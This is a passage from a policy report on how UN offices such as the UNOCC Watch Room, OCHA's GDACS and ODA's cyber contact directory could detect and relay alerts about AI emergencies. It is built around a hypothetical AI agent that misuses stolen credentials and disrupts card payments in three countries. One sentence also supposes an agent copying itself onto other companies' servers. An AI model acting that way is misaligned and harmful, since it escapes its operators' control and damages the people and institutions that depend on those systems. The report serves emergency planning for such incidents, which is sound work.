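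But the manual is written for peacekeeping missions. Under it, crises should be handled at the lowest level that can do so effectively, with support from headquarters, and the most senior UN official in the country is responsible for coordination. The payments case involves three countries, a private company and perhaps no mission in any of them. Headquarters would then have nobody to support and would have to coordinate the response itself. The head of peacekeeping would not be an obvious chair either. The Secretary-General would need to decide beforehand who would act as Crisis Manager, because otherwise the first meeting could begin with a dispute over who should lead it.

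### The reports come from the UN's own staff

UNOCC's reporting system works partly because missions have to use it. Each Head of Mission must issue instructions on who reports what and when, and UNOCC's director monitors whether missions comply. A Watch Room officer who finds a report confusing can ring a colleague in the field and expect an answer. UNOCC has no such relationship with AI companies or, in most cases, with the government agencies that supervise them. An engineer on a company's night shift would probably want to speak to a lawyer before answering questions from the UN.

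A mission also does much of the checking before a report reaches New York. Its daily reports must indicate how reliable each source is and how credible the information is. If several AI companies and ministries reported the same incident directly to UNOCC, the Watch Room would have to reconcile their accounts itself, without knowing any of the people involved.

A government could fill part of this gap by giving one national office the job that a Joint Operations Centre does for a mission. The office would collect reports from companies, regulators and cyber specialists, resolve obvious contradictions and send a single account to New York. It would have more to do than the 24-hour contact point that Truby proposes, which would only have to answer calls. A large cyber agency could probably manage this. A small state might struggle to find even the six duty officers that a mission needs, and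 would have to rely on someone at home with a mobile phone, much as OCHA seems to do.

Even within the UN, information does not always reach headquarters. Willmot found that offices in New York struggled to learn what was happening in countries where the UN had no unit dedicated to monitoring events, and that they sometimes lacked the authority to request information from UN staff there. Where the UN had no mission, relief team or specialist adviser, its country staff relied heavily on the news and their security officers. Most of the companies that build frontier AI are based in the United States and China, which host no peacekeeping missions and are very unlikely to. Unless somebody in those countries chose to call, the Watch Room would probably learn of an AI incident there from the news.

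The four regional desks would also be poorly suited to AI alerts. In 2019, one desk covered the United States, China and Europe, so it would have received most of the calls about frontier AI on top of its ordinary work. An incident that hit banks in both Europe and Africa would have involved at least two desks, and someone would have had to decide which was in charge. Neither problem would be hard to fix if someone dealt with it before the first call.

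### The reports go up to UN officials, not out to capitals

Only UN staff read a mission's daily report. They include UNOCC staff, senior staff and desk officers in the peacekeeping, political and support departments, and authorised people in the Secretary-General's office and the Department of Safety and Security. A fairly senior official has to approve each reader at headquarters. The reports are confidential by default, and staff may not publish them even in edited form. Staff can send non-sensitive Flash Reports by ordinary e-mail, but the Watch Room's instructions concern headquarters staff and don't mention sending the reports to governments.

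Some of the information does reach governments later. The Secretariat uses the missions' weekly reports to write briefing notes for the Security Council, and the peacekeeping and support departments use Flash Reports to help keep the Council and the countries that supply troops and police informed. Willmot also describes informal monthly oral briefings to the Council, which began in 2016 and had no written text. These channels reach a minority of the 193 member states, and the departments decide what to pass on and when. A health ministry outside that group would hear nothing from UNOCC during an emergency that threatened its hospitals.

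Sending alerts to governments has some precedent, since the Situation Center of 1993 was meant to link the field with diplomats in New York as well as with headquarters. The Watch Room could begin with the after-hours phone numbers of member states' missions to the UN, which would be quicker than building a list of technical contacts in 193 capitals. But a diplomat woken at night would then have to find the right person in a cyber agency at home, so the list would be worth making for warnings that might be useful for only a few hours.

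Secrecy would be harder to sort out than the contact list. Willmot argues that the UN should keep its information products internal and never make them public, so that its information-gathering doesn't become a political weapon. She has good reason, given how often governments have blocked earlier efforts. But an AI alert desk would have to share its warnings, because one that stayed in New York would not help pharmacies stay open. A government that reported trouble on its own networks could agree to let the UN share its report. It could not consent on behalf of the country whose company had built the suspect AI agent, and that country might object strongly to the company being named to every other government. One solution would be for the first alert to describe the symptoms and immediate precautions, and to name the agent only where recipients needed the name to protect themselves. In the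 payments case they would need it, because a bank can't cut off an agent without knowing which one it is.

Two of the failures that Willmot describes suggest how such an objection might work in practice. Before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the Secretariat had information that it might be coming but did not share this with the Security Council, largely because Rwanda was then a member. During the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2008–09, the UN had no established process for collecting information about atrocities. Staff improvised one, but the information still did not reach the Council.

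Rwanda held a temporary seat on the Security Council, while the United States and China have permanent seats and vetoes. A UN official with an unconfirmed report about an American or Chinese AI system would have at least as much reason to hesitate, and could usually find a respectable argument for waiting for confirmation. Willmot traces the two failures partly to confusion about who had to get which information to whom, and by when. An automatic rule would help with AI alerts. The duty officer would have to pass on any notification that came from a verified contact point and reached an agreed level of severity, without considering whether it was politically convenient.

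### What Willmot found in 2017, and what has changed

Willmot based her study on documents, a workshop in New York and visits in late 2016 to several countries, including Colombia, Lebanon and South Sudan. She identified four main gaps. The UN had hardly any staff dedicated to situational awareness at regional level, and none in its ordinary country teams. Little of the UN's analysis was predictive, and little of it combined political, security, humanitarian, human rights and development information. Many departments had good analysts, but they worked mainly for their own department.

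She judged that UNOCC did well at monitoring events around the clock, reporting current information and supporting crisis management. It did poorly at joint analysis, because departments did not cooperate enough, the centre lacked the authority to make them, and it had too few analysts. Senior officials complained of getting too much information. One leader in the field asked for a short list of the facts needed for decisions.

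She judged UNOCC good at the tasks needed to relay AI alerts through the Watch Room, but weak at combining knowledge from different fields. Triage in the payments case would require that skill, because somebody has to put together what bankers, cyber specialists and the agent's developer each know. Officials already receive more than they can read, so they will not welcome a stream of AI alerts unless most of the alerts call for a decision.

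Willmot was arguing for a larger system, with a senior adviser to the Secretary-General and a network of new information centres, so she had a reason to look for gaps. She also quotes unnamed officials whose claims outsiders cannot check. But she had helped create UNOCC and still criticised it. A high-level panel on peace operations had also complained in 2015 about the UN's weak capacity for early warning and joint analysis. Her main findings are probably sound for 2017.

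Some arrangements have changed since then. Willmot hoped that Guterres's decision to bring UNOCC fully into his Executive Office would give it more authority over departments that held back information. The undated vacancy notices also place it there. The UN adopted an organisation-wide crisis management policy in 2018 and replaced the missions' 2012 reporting procedure in 2019. When Willmot wrote, no rule required UN country teams to share information regularly with a mission's Joint Operations Centre. Under the 2019 procedure, they should do so, but only "as appropriate", which leaves a reluctant agency plenty of room to withhold information.

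Other evidence suggests that the UN's desks remain only partly joined. Willmot described UNOCC as a merger that included the security department's communications centre. In an undated vacancy notice, UNDSS says that centre shares premises with UNOCC but belongs to one of the department's own divisions. Another undated notice, UNDSS's *Chief of Section, Operations Centre*, describes a separate operations centre that coordinates its reporting with UNOCC. Sharing premises helps, but a call about an AI incident could still reach the security desk first, and its staff would have to know to pass it to the Watch Room.

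No later study of similar breadth seems to have examined whether the reforms improved joint analysis. There is even less evidence about speed, which matters more for relaying alerts. The Watch Room presumably records when each Flash Report arrives and when the first senior official hears of it, but the UN does not appear to have published those times. Outsiders therefore have little way to check how quickly the desk works overnight.

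## How OCHA detects, alerts and deploys

UNOCC's Watch Room reports to UN officials, but OCHA has had instructions since 1991 to warn governments. OCHA also helps run a system that can alert thousands of people within half an hour of an earthquake. For both reasons, it looks better suited to AI alerts than UNOCC. However, the system's speed comes mostly from seismometers, and nobody has comparable instruments for AI.

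### A duty to warn governments and a limited right to help them

OCHA's mandate comes from UN General Assembly resolution 46/182, *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*. According to OCHA, UN agencies failed to coordinate their help for displaced people during the Gulf War and duplicated each other's work. The Assembly responded in December 1991 by creating the post of Emergency Relief Coordinator, with direct access to the Secretary-General. The Coordinator now also heads OCHA, as an Under-Secretary-General.

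The Coordinator handles requests from governments for relief that several agencies must deliver together, organises assessments of what people need, and negotiates access for aid workers. The Assembly also told the Coordinator to collect early-warning information on "natural disasters and other emergencies" and provide it, without restriction and in good time, to "all interested Governments and concerned authorities". It did not define "other emergencies", so the text neither includes AI nor rules it out.

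The Assembly was more cautious about sending help. The rule of consent in OCHA's handbook comes from this resolution, under which relief should also, in principle, follow an appeal from the affected country. The rule rests on respect for sovereignty and on the principle that each state has the first responsibility for disaster victims on its territory and should lead the response. Consent also matters in practice because the government controls the airports and issues the visas.

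Either a country's government or the UN's coordinator there can request an assessment team, according to *UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC)*, a page from Norway's civil protection directorate (DSB). The government still has to let the team in.

The need for consent would delay relief but not a warning. A warning is most useful in the first hours and relief in the days that follow, so the delay would do less harm than it might seem.

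### From the first shock to the scale-up decision

Suppose a magnitude 6.2 earthquake strikes a populated valley at three in the morning. The US Geological Survey (USGS) is likely to be the first organisation to tell the outside world. Within a few minutes, it usually publishes a map of how hard the ground shook.

That map goes into the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), which OCHA, the European Commission and the UN's satellite centre launched in 2004. The Commission's Joint Research Centre calculates the alerts, and OCHA's office in Geneva is the secretariat. GDACS gives each event a colour. Green means the country is unlikely to need international aid, orange means it may, and red means it probably will. The Centre's user manual, *Multi-hazard Early Warning System* (Masante, Barantiev and colleagues, 2025), puts the average time from the shock to publication at 23.6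 minutes. The USGS makes its own estimate of deaths and losses, which is generally available within 30 minutes, according to its *PAGER* (2010).

GDACS then sends e-mails and text messages to people who have asked for alerts about that hazard, region and colour. It counts some 25,000 subscribers. Aykut, Günsoy and Yıldırım analysed earthquake alerts from 2020 to 2024 in *Using GDACS to anticipate clinical and operational burden after earthquakes*. Counting each event once per country, they found 85 orange or red cases, of which 17 were red. That is about 17 orange or red cases a year, few enough for a duty officer to read every one.

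A red alert usually also opens a discussion on the Virtual On-Site Operations Coordination Centre (Virtual OSOCC), an online forum restricted to disaster managers, according to INSARAG (2024). Rescue teams use it to see who else is coming and with what equipment. A leaflet for UN assessment teams by INSARAG (2024) lists other information that people post there, such as whether the government has accepted help, which communications still work and what the visa rules are. OCHA manages the forum, and a dedicated team supervises it around the clock, according to a GDACS flyer. OCHA may therefore have better night cover than a single duty officer with a mobile phone.

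OCHA also begins to assemble a United Nations Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) team, often before anyone has asked for one. It draws the members from governments, UN agencies and partner organisations. OCHA sends them an "M1" message to find out whether they are free, which airport is nearest and when they could leave. It then announces the chosen members in "M2" and deploys them with "M3a". OCHA expects members to be able to deploy anywhere in the world within 12 to 48 hours of a request. In the affected country, they assess needs, manage information and help the government coordinate arriving foreign teams, at no cost to the country.

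Money comes from the Central Emergency Response Fund and from appeals to donors. In 1991 the Assembly told the Secretary-General to start the fund, then under another name, with $50 million in voluntary contributions, so that agencies could begin work before donations for a particular disaster came in. The Assembly asked for rules that would let agencies spend quickly but set no deadline for payments. It said the first joint appeal should go out within a week.

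For the most serious disasters, the Coordinator can order a "scale-up" of the whole relief system. The decision involves the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which the Coordinator leads and which brings together 18 organisations and networks from the UN, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and the rest of the aid sector. IASC (2024) describes a scale-up as a set of internal measures for crises that exceed the agencies' capacity to lead, coordinate and deliver aid. Under IASC's *Protocol 1. Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation, Definition and Procedures* (2018), the Coordinator consults the heads of the member organisations and the UN's coordinator in the country, then weighs the scale, complexity and urgency of the crisis, the capacity to respond, and the risk of failing the people affected. IASC's *Emergency Response* limits the measures to six months, with one three-month extension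 in exceptional cases.

### How GDACS arrives at a colour

GDACS's published formula for earthquakes uses both magnitude, which describes the earthquake as a whole, and intensity, which describes how strongly the ground shook at a particular place. Suppose 50,000 people in the valley experienced intensity VII ("very strong"), 3,000 experienced VIII and 200 experienced IX.

1. The software weights people by intensity. Each person at IX counts as ten, each at VIII as one and each at VII as a tenth. That gives 2,000 + 3,000 + 5,000 = 10,000.
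2. It converts this number into a raw score: −0.59 + 0.53 × log₁₀(10,000) = −0.59 + 2.12 = 1.53.
3. It corrects the score for how deadly similar earthquakes in the country have been since 2006. In most countries the correction is a number between −1 and +1. If it is zero here, the score stays at 1.53, which corresponds to roughly 10 to 100 casualties.
4. It multiplies the result by a factor for the country's lack of coping capacity, which runs from 0.5 for Switzerland to 1.5 for South Sudan.

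A score below 1 is green, a score from 1 up to 2 is orange, and a score of 2 or more is red. The valley scores 0.77 (green) with Switzerland's factor and 2.30 (red) with South Sudan's, though the two countries' real corrections in the third step might differ. The same shaking would therefore get almost no attention from foreign rescue teams if it happened in Switzerland, but would prompt them to prepare to leave if it happened in South Sudan. GDACS is estimating whether a country will need outside help, and a duty officer would have to ask a similar question about an AI emergency.

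The formula uses a logarithm, so rough population figures have little effect on the result. Doubling the number of people at every intensity adds only 0.16 to the raw score. Errors in location can matter more. Masante and colleagues warn that an early error of 40 kilometres in the epicentre can substantially change the number of people exposed, and therefore the alert's colour. They present the alerts as a quick approximation that should not replace warnings from national authorities.

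### What instruments bought after the Kamchatka earthquake

In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, which the United States runs in Hawaii, issued its first threat messages within 10 minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. Across the Pacific, in Ecuador's Galápagos Islands, the authorities evacuated more than 2,300 people hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived, according to a UN study reported by allAfrica (2026). GDACS's thresholds for the highest wave at any coast are 1 metre for orange and 3 metres for red, so a wave of that height falls in the orange range.

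The Galápagos had those hours because seismic waves travel much faster than a tsunami. Instruments around the Pacific could register the earthquake before the tsunami reached most of the coasts in danger. Forecasters did not have to wait for a government to admit that something was wrong. They could also start before they knew exactly how the fault had moved, which only becomes clear after a few hours. The Joint Research Centre's own tsunami system estimates the movement and runs a simulation in two or three minutes. If the simulation fails, the system looks up the closest match among more than 132,000 precalculated scenarios.

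An AI desk could copy some of that preparation. In the payments case, a list of the AI agent's customers would show within minutes which other processors lease it. The agent's developer presumably has such a list and might agree to keep it ready for emergencies, even if it would never give it to the UN in advance. The list would be much less precise than a tsunami simulation, but with it the desk would know whom to call first.

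The same UN study found that 136 countries report having early-warning systems for several hazards, while about one in three countries do not. Deaths from disasters are 6.1 times lower in countries with good systems than in those with weaker ones, although countries with good systems are probably also richer and better built. Speaking about the shortage of weather stations in Africa, Guterres said, "We cannot warn people about what we cannot see." Even the richest governments cannot see much of what happens inside AI companies.

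### No sensors, no epicentre and no agreed scale

Any seismometer in range can detect an earthquake, whoever owns the land. In the payments case, the evidence stays in the processor's logs, so OCHA would have nothing to put into a formula until the company or its national agency called. GDACS on its own would not detect even a very large AI incident, because it covers only earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, cyclones, volcanoes, droughts and wildfires.

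The GDACS partners could in principle add AI emergencies to the hazards they cover, but they have added natural hazards slowly. According to GDACS's *Establishment of network structure and governance*, the system covered earthquakes, floods and tsunamis from 2004, cyclones from 2011, droughts from 2017, volcanoes from 2019 and wildfires from 2021. Scientists had been measuring all of these for decades, whereas an AI module would have to start without a comparable stream of data.

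The missing epicentre causes a different problem, because GDACS uses a location to work out whose population to count, and OCHA uses it to work out whose government to ask for consent. The AI agent in the payments case might run in a data centre in a fourth country and belong to a company in a fifth. OCHA would look first at the places where people could not get medicine, which is sensible for relief. But the fourth and fifth countries might matter more for stopping the harm, and neither would have victims or a reason to request a UN team.

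The severity of AI emergencies would also be harder to score. Seismologists have an accepted way to describe shaking, and GDACS could calibrate its scores against deaths from past earthquakes. Nobody has a comparable record of AI emergencies to use in calculating how many people a faulty agent is likely to harm. Experts could still write severity criteria and apply them by judgement, but the result would be an informed opinion and would take longer than 23.6 minutes if the experts weren't immediately available.

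Even the parts of the GDACS formula that look general might mislead in an AI emergency. The coping-capacity factor is based on a country's formal disaster arrangements, government efforts and infrastructure, so a rich country would normally score well. But if nearly everybody there pays by card and pharmacies check prescriptions online, a payments failure could do more harm than in a poorer country where people still carry cash. The factor used for earthquakes would then lower the alert score for the country that suffers more. An AI scale would need to measure separately how much a country depends on the system that failed.

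### Software that scans public posts

OCHA has one source of early signals that is not limited to natural hazards. UN staff use First Alert, a commercial product from Dataminr that searches thousands of public sources and sends real-time alerts matching each user's preferences. Vacarelu's undated announcement, *UN Global Pulse, Dataminr Partnership Equips UN Teams with AI Tech*, put the number of UN users in the hundreds. One of them, an OCHA programme officer in Sudan, valued the posts in Arabic from local people without large followings, whom she would otherwise have missed. Vacarelu worked for UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation office and Dataminr's partner in the project, so her account is partly publicity. The tool seems to have still been in use in 2024, because OCHA's handbook from that year lists Dataminr among the sources of remote support for assessment teams.

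First Alert might detect the payments failure before any government reported it. People whose cards don't work complain online, and a cluster of complaints from three neighbouring countries would be a useful signal. But few people buy anything at four on a Sunday morning, so the complaints might start several hours after the engineers first saw the problem. Someone at OCHA would also need to have already set the tool to look for failing payments, and a relief worker in Sudan has little reason to do that.

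The tool could find the harm but probably not the cause. Customers would post that their cards had stopped working, but they could not see the processor's logs. If somebody online blamed AI, the duty officer would have no good way to tell whether the person was a knowledgeable employee or a stranger guessing. Once a guess spread, the officer might see it thousands of times. An incident that had not yet hurt anyone, such as an agent copying itself to other companies' servers, might produce no public posts. If the incident took down internet access, posts would stop coming from the worst-hit places.

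Open-source alerts would be most useful for checking reports and prompting questions. After a national agency called about an outage, an officer could use them to see whether other countries had similar outages. An unexplained cluster of outages would also be a good enough reason to telephone an agency that had not called.

### The parts of OCHA's system that could serve an AI emergency

OCHA could use several parts of this system for an AI emergency without waiting for better instruments. The parts that deal with people and supplies would need the least change.

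| Step | Stated time for an earthquake | Possible use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shaking map within a few minutes | None; a company or government has to report |
| GDACS alert | 23.6 minutes on average | The contact list, but not the automatic score |
| Virtual OSOCC | Supervised around the clock | A restricted page that staff open by hand |
| UNDAC team | 12–48 hours after a request | Help with physical consequences |
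| Emergency money | First joint appeal within a week | Relief supplies |
| Scale-up | Up to six months, with one possible extension of three | Only if the harm outgrows ordinary relief |

Anyone can subscribe to GDACS alerts, but the Virtual OSOCC admits only disaster managers, and moderators check what they post. An AI alert could follow the same pattern, with a public warning for everyone and further details only for responders. OCHA would need to invite national cyber agencies to the forum, because an earthquake rescuer can do little with a list of compromised credentials. The forum has 19,000 registered users according to GDACS and about 9,000 according to Masante and colleagues, and OCHA would want to keep the technical details from most of them.

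Two of the UNDAC messages would be worth copying. "M0 – Be Aware" notifies members of a possible emergency and requires no action, and "M3b – Stand Down" cancels an earlier message. A duty officer with an unconfirmed report of an AI incident could send the equivalent of an M0 with little disruption, since nobody would have to deploy or shut down a service such as a bank. A formal cancellation would help just as much, because an agency that had disconnected an AI agent might otherwise not know, days later, whether it could reconnect it.

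The assessment team would be useful once an AI failure had physical effects. If the pharmacies stayed closed for days, a team could help the health ministry find where medicine had run short and organise deliveries. If networks had gone down, it could call on partners such as Télécoms Sans Frontières, a charity that can send telecommunications specialists within 24 hours. But restoring communications would not remove a faulty agent from a bank's systems. OCHA's 2025 short handbook lists team functions including search and rescue, medical teams, environmental emergencies and relations with the military, but none for cyber incidents or AI.

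OCHA might fill that gap with a roster of AI specialists. The UN already has a roster for environmental emergencies, and UNDAC members who find a damaged chemical plant can call in specialists to assess it. In 1991 the Assembly asked for a central register of technical specialists whom the UN could call on at short notice, and it did not limit their fields. OCHA could therefore argue that it may list AI specialists without a new resolution. It would still have to find people whom governments trusted, and it is short of money.

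A scale-up would come much later, if at all. It mobilises aid agencies and gives the Coordinator no authority over AI companies or the governments that regulate them. The arrangements offer a precedent for involving a technical body in the decision. According to the emergency manual of IOM, the UN's migration agency, the head of the World Health Organization has a role when the crisis is an infectious disease. No UN agency has a comparable position for AI.

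OCHA can't help with technical containment, because its system is built on the assumption that nobody can control the cause. Rescuers can't stop an earthquake, so they deal with the damage. But an AI agent with stolen credentials may keep doing damage until somebody revokes them. Revoking them could be the most urgent task, and it would fall to the processor, the agent's developer and the national authorities, probably before an UNDAC team had reached the airport.

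## Security, cyber and technology contact points elsewhere in the UN

UNOCC and OCHA appear to have no list of national officials who deal with cyber incidents, but another part of the Secretariat, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (ODA), manages a directory of such officials, named by their governments. This directory may be the closest thing the UN has to a contact list for AI alerts. Other UN units have night staff, cyber specialists or responsibility for AI policy.

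| Unit | Who normally contacts it | Hours | Subject | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Security Information Centre | UN field security officers | Around the clock | Threats to UN staff and premises | UN security officers worldwide and regional desks at headquarters |
| UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) | UN bodies that use its services | Unconfirmed | Attacks on their networks | Those bodies' cyber staff |
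| ODET | UN leaders, UN bodies and governments | Probably office hours | Digital and AI policy | The same people |
| Cyber contact directory, managed by ODA | Governments | Vary by country | Cyber incidents | Diplomatic and technical contacts in more than 120 countries |

### A night desk for the safety of UN staff

In the payments case, the Global Security Information Centre might hear of the trouble before any cyber agency called. UN staff who could not buy medicine would probably tell their local security officer, who can reach the centre at any hour. UNDSS says more than 50 organisations belong to the UN's security management system, so relief and development staff could send reports from countries with no peacekeeping mission. UNOCC has often struggled to get information from those countries.

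The centre would learn about the closed pharmacies but not about the AI agent. A security officer could advise colleagues to carry cash and stock up on medicine, but the centre has no stated duty to warn the health ministry. When hiring an assistant for the centre, UNDSS asks for several years' experience in administration, communications or security, but not for cyber qualifications.

An outside caller might also have trouble finding the right desk. According to UNDSS, its Operations Centre also monitors field reports and the news, and sends out the department's mass correspondence. The two centres' duties overlap so much that one may have replaced the other, but the department's vacancy notices place them in different divisions, with no explanation of how they are related. A protocol for AI alerts would need a single number that is kept current.

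### Cyber specialists who work for UN bodies

UNICC, which provides computing services to the UN system, tested a security operations centre in 2017–18 with help from UN Women. UNICC's *Common Secure Security Operations Centre* explains that the project also set up a computer forensics team and an emergency response team through which UN agencies could help each other. The centre's staff monitor clients' networks, analyse suspicious events and respond to them. According to UNICC's *Cybersecurity solutions*, 90 partners use its security services. UNICC (2023) counted more than 80 clients and partner organisations for all its work.

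UNICC already does much of what an AI alert desk would do, but only for its clients. Its security team can quickly triage cyber threat alerts, add context and pass them on to subscribers, according to UNICC (2020). UNICC is describing its own services, but its claims have some outside support: in 2021 the UN's independent inspectors encouraged all UN agencies to draw on its expertise.

Many security operations centres work around the clock, but UNICC does not give hours in its description of the service. The Watch Room would need to ask UNICC before relying on it at night or on weekends.

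If a UN body leased the same AI agent as the payment processor, UNICC could search that body's logs for the agent's credentials and help to cut it off. The Watch Room would then have technical evidence from the UN's own networks, so nobody could accuse a government or company of shaping it. If no UN body leased the agent, UNICC would have nothing of its own to examine, but it could still help the duty officer ask better questions, such as whether the credentials worked on other systems. The Secretariat could probably arrange UNICC's help through a service agreement, without a new mandate from member states. UNICC lists forensics and tests of network defences among its services, but nothing specific to investigating AI systems.

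### The office with the AI remit

ODET advertises no night phone number, and there is no public evidence that it has an internal duty roster or a protocol for AI incidents. It may still have either, since a roster might be just a few private phone numbers. Chatham House researchers apparently knew of no incident protocols at ODET in 2026, because they suggested that it could write some, but they could easily have missed an internal procedure.

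Chatham House also names ODET and ODA as offices that could hold ready-made tools for particular kinds of crisis. The pairing makes sense because ODA has the cyber contacts and ODET has the AI remit. But neither is known to keep AI specialists on call, so a joint protocol would still need to include a contact for technical advice.

### A directory that took eleven years

A UN expert group first mentioned national contact points for cyber crises in 2013, and another proposed a directory in 2015. In 2022 an open-ended working group, in which every member state could take part, agreed to create one. Dominioni (2026) recounts this history in *Confidence-building measures*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. ODA asked governments for names in January 2024 and launched the directory on 9 May 2024, by which time 92 states had nominated contacts.

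The directory has grown since then. Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy, later reported 116 countries and nearly 300 individual contacts. The latest public figure appears to be more than 120 countries in October 2025, from UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). About 70 member states were still missing. The total does not show whether the countries with the most advanced AI companies have named contacts.

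Governments can name both diplomatic and technical contacts. According to PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, Russia suggested in 2022 that the diplomatic contact should arrange consultations and handle political questions, while the technical contact should share threat data and provide help. In the payments case, a technical contact in the developer's country could ask the developer which other processors lease the agent. The diplomatic contact could assure that country that nobody was accusing it of an attack.

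The working group's chair circulated draft rules in 2023 that would put the directory on a password-protected website. A government would request access through its mission in New York and decide for itself how to answer any message. The draft is in UN OEWG's *Letter from OEWG Chair 28 February 2023* (2023), and the final text may differ. An AI company would have to go through its government. Some states suggested separate contacts for private companies, but others, including China and the United States, were wary of giving companies specific roles.

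### What the tests show

ODA held the first "ping test" in June 2024, e-mailing the registered contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It held another in December 2024, which one of its officials called successful, according to Digital Watch. In March 2025 ODA, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union ran the first simulation exercise. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*, published beforehand, the exercise was meant to teach contacts to use the directory and to clarify their roles.

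ODA does not appear to have published how many contacts answered the ping tests, how quickly they answered, or what went wrong in the exercise, so "successful" might mean that nearly everybody replied or only that the system worked. Even a perfect result would not show that the contacts could handle an AI emergency. A contact who received a message from the Watch Room at 4 a.m. on Sunday would pass the test by answering just before 4 a.m. on Monday, when the pharmacies would have been closed for a day. An unannounced phone call in the middle of the contact's night would be a better test.

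There is also little public evidence of how the directory works in a real emergency. In July 2026 Tonga told other governments that it had received rapid help through existing relationships with partners after an attack on its health system the previous year. It called the directory a flagship achievement but did not credit it with that help, and it was still working to complete and update its own entry. Its statement is in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript that may contain errors. This is only one case, but a directory should be useful when a small country's health system is attacked.

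### Its place in the permanent cyber mechanism

The working group finished in July 2025. On 1 December the General Assembly endorsed a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all member states and has ODA as its secretariat, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*. The working group's final report transferred the directory to the new body and required regular ping tests and simulations.

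The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026. The head of ODA, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the session's chair both named AI among the technologies affecting cyber threats. A group of experts could discuss AI alerts when the mechanism's thematic groups meet on 7–11 December 2026. Any decision would need consensus, which may be hard to reach. According to the United Nations' transcript of the opening meeting (2026), governments failed to agree on an agenda in March and adopted one only in July, after months of consultations.

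Most governments that spoke about the directory wanted to improve it, but they disagreed about how much to expect of it. Russia pressed for improvements and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian association. The EU regards the directory as a voluntary tool for governments that have no better way to reach each other. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, warns against duplicating existing networks. Australia asked governments not to overwhelm the contacts or expect too much of them. Argentina said ping tests would not suffice unless governments also trusted the directory enough to use it.

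### How close the directory comes to an AI alert list

The directory seems to be the UN's best list of people to contact. It includes technical officials in many capitals who should understand a message about stolen credentials. It also covers incidents that affect critical infrastructure, so the three governments in the payments case could use it without first proving that AI was involved. They could also look for contacts in the countries where the agent runs and where its developer is based.

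Some networks outside ODA's directory are better in particular respects. Vanuatu mentioned a 24-hour network under the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but it exists to help with criminal investigations, and an AI agent may malfunction without anybody committing a crime. National computer emergency response teams often know each other from earlier incidents, so they may get a useful answer faster than an official who has only a name from a directory. The directory's advantage is that it includes both diplomats and technical staff from countries in rival blocs.

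Cyber contacts are less suitable when an AI emergency is not a cyber incident. If somebody used an AI system to help design a biological weapon, the warning would need to reach people in health ministries, laboratories and security services. A cyber contact could forward the message, but would first have to work out whom to call. An AI alert list would need a contact in each country who could reach all of these people.

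The larger difference is that no central desk handles messages sent using the directory. One government looks up another's contact and writes to it directly. ODA maintains and tests the list, but its published role does not include checking incoming reports, comparing them or judging how serious they are. If three governments each wrote to a different country about failing card payments, nobody would be responsible for noticing that all three had mentioned the same AI agent.

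Governments have resisted some of the changes that would fill this gap. According to Dominioni, some objected to adding a platform for sharing information in real time, and some to using the directory for political assessments of other states' conduct. They also failed to agree on a common glossary and have not agreed on a standard message template. One government might therefore call an incident critical while another called it routine. Relaying the sender's own words should worry governments less than a UN assessment would, though some might object to relaying too.

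A relay might not be technically difficult. ODA already e-mails all the contacts at once when it runs a ping test, and the same mailing list could carry an alert from the Watch Room. A call or text message would also be necessary, because an e-mail sent at night might go unread until morning. Getting permission would be harder, because governments gave ODA these names for communication between states about cyber incidents. Using them for UN alerts about AI would probably require consent from the Global Mechanism, or at least from each government that wanted to take part.

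A separate AI list would avoid that negotiation but create more work for small countries. Vanuatu said the same few officials often have to staff the directory, the cybercrime network, the links between response teams and the regional arrangements. With an AI list, they would have one more channel to watch and might receive the same alert several times. Governments could reduce the burden by naming the same office for both AI and cyber alerts, provided someone there could answer at night and knew whom to call in the health ministry.

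## Whether an AI incident counts as a crisis under UN rules

A duty officer can pass on a warning about almost anything, but the UN convenes its senior leaders under its crisis procedures only for events it regards as crises. Its published documents define a crisis in three different ways, and an AI emergency that clearly met one definition might not meet another.

### The 2019 definition and its five features

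In paragraph 38 of its 2019 reporting procedure, the UN Department of Peace Operations defines a crisis as an incident or situation, natural or human-made, that requires a coordinated response from across the UN. The reason may be its magnitude, its complexity or the gravity of its potential consequences. The department adds that such situations "include two or more of the following":

1. an exceptional risk to the safety and security of UN staff, premises and assets
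2. an exceptional threat to the functioning of a UN mission or other field presence
3. an exceptional threat to carrying out the mandate of that mission or presence
4. a possible significant humanitarian impact
5. possible serious violations of international human rights or humanitarian law

An incident's cause doesn't affect whether it counts as a crisis, so nobody would have to prove that an AI system was behind an outage before calling it one. The humanitarian harm and the rights violations need only be possible, so officials could take pharmacy closures into account before anybody had died for lack of medicine.

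The stricter reading, that a crisis must have at least two of the listed features, seems more likely, because there would be little reason to say "two or more" if the features were only examples. The table below uses this reading. But the word "include" also allows a looser one, under which an event with one feature or none could still be a crisis if it needed a response from across the UN. Anyone who wanted to call the UN's leaders together could reasonably argue for the looser reading.

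The department wrote the definition for peacekeeping. A mission can also activate its own crisis procedures for a smaller event that requires coordination only among its own units. If the payments failure hit a country with peacekeepers, the mission could act locally while headquarters in New York was still deciding whether the event was a crisis.

### The UN-wide policy

The UN also has a crisis management policy for the whole organisation, and the policy's definition of a crisis has changed. *How to communicate in a crisis* (2017), the UN Communications Group's procedure for UN press offices, quotes an early version. That version has no list of features, only the general test of whether an event needs a coordinated response from across the UN. The group's examples range from natural disasters and terrorism to damage to the UN's reputation, such as multiple cases of sexual exploitation.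 An AI emergency would easily fit this early definition.

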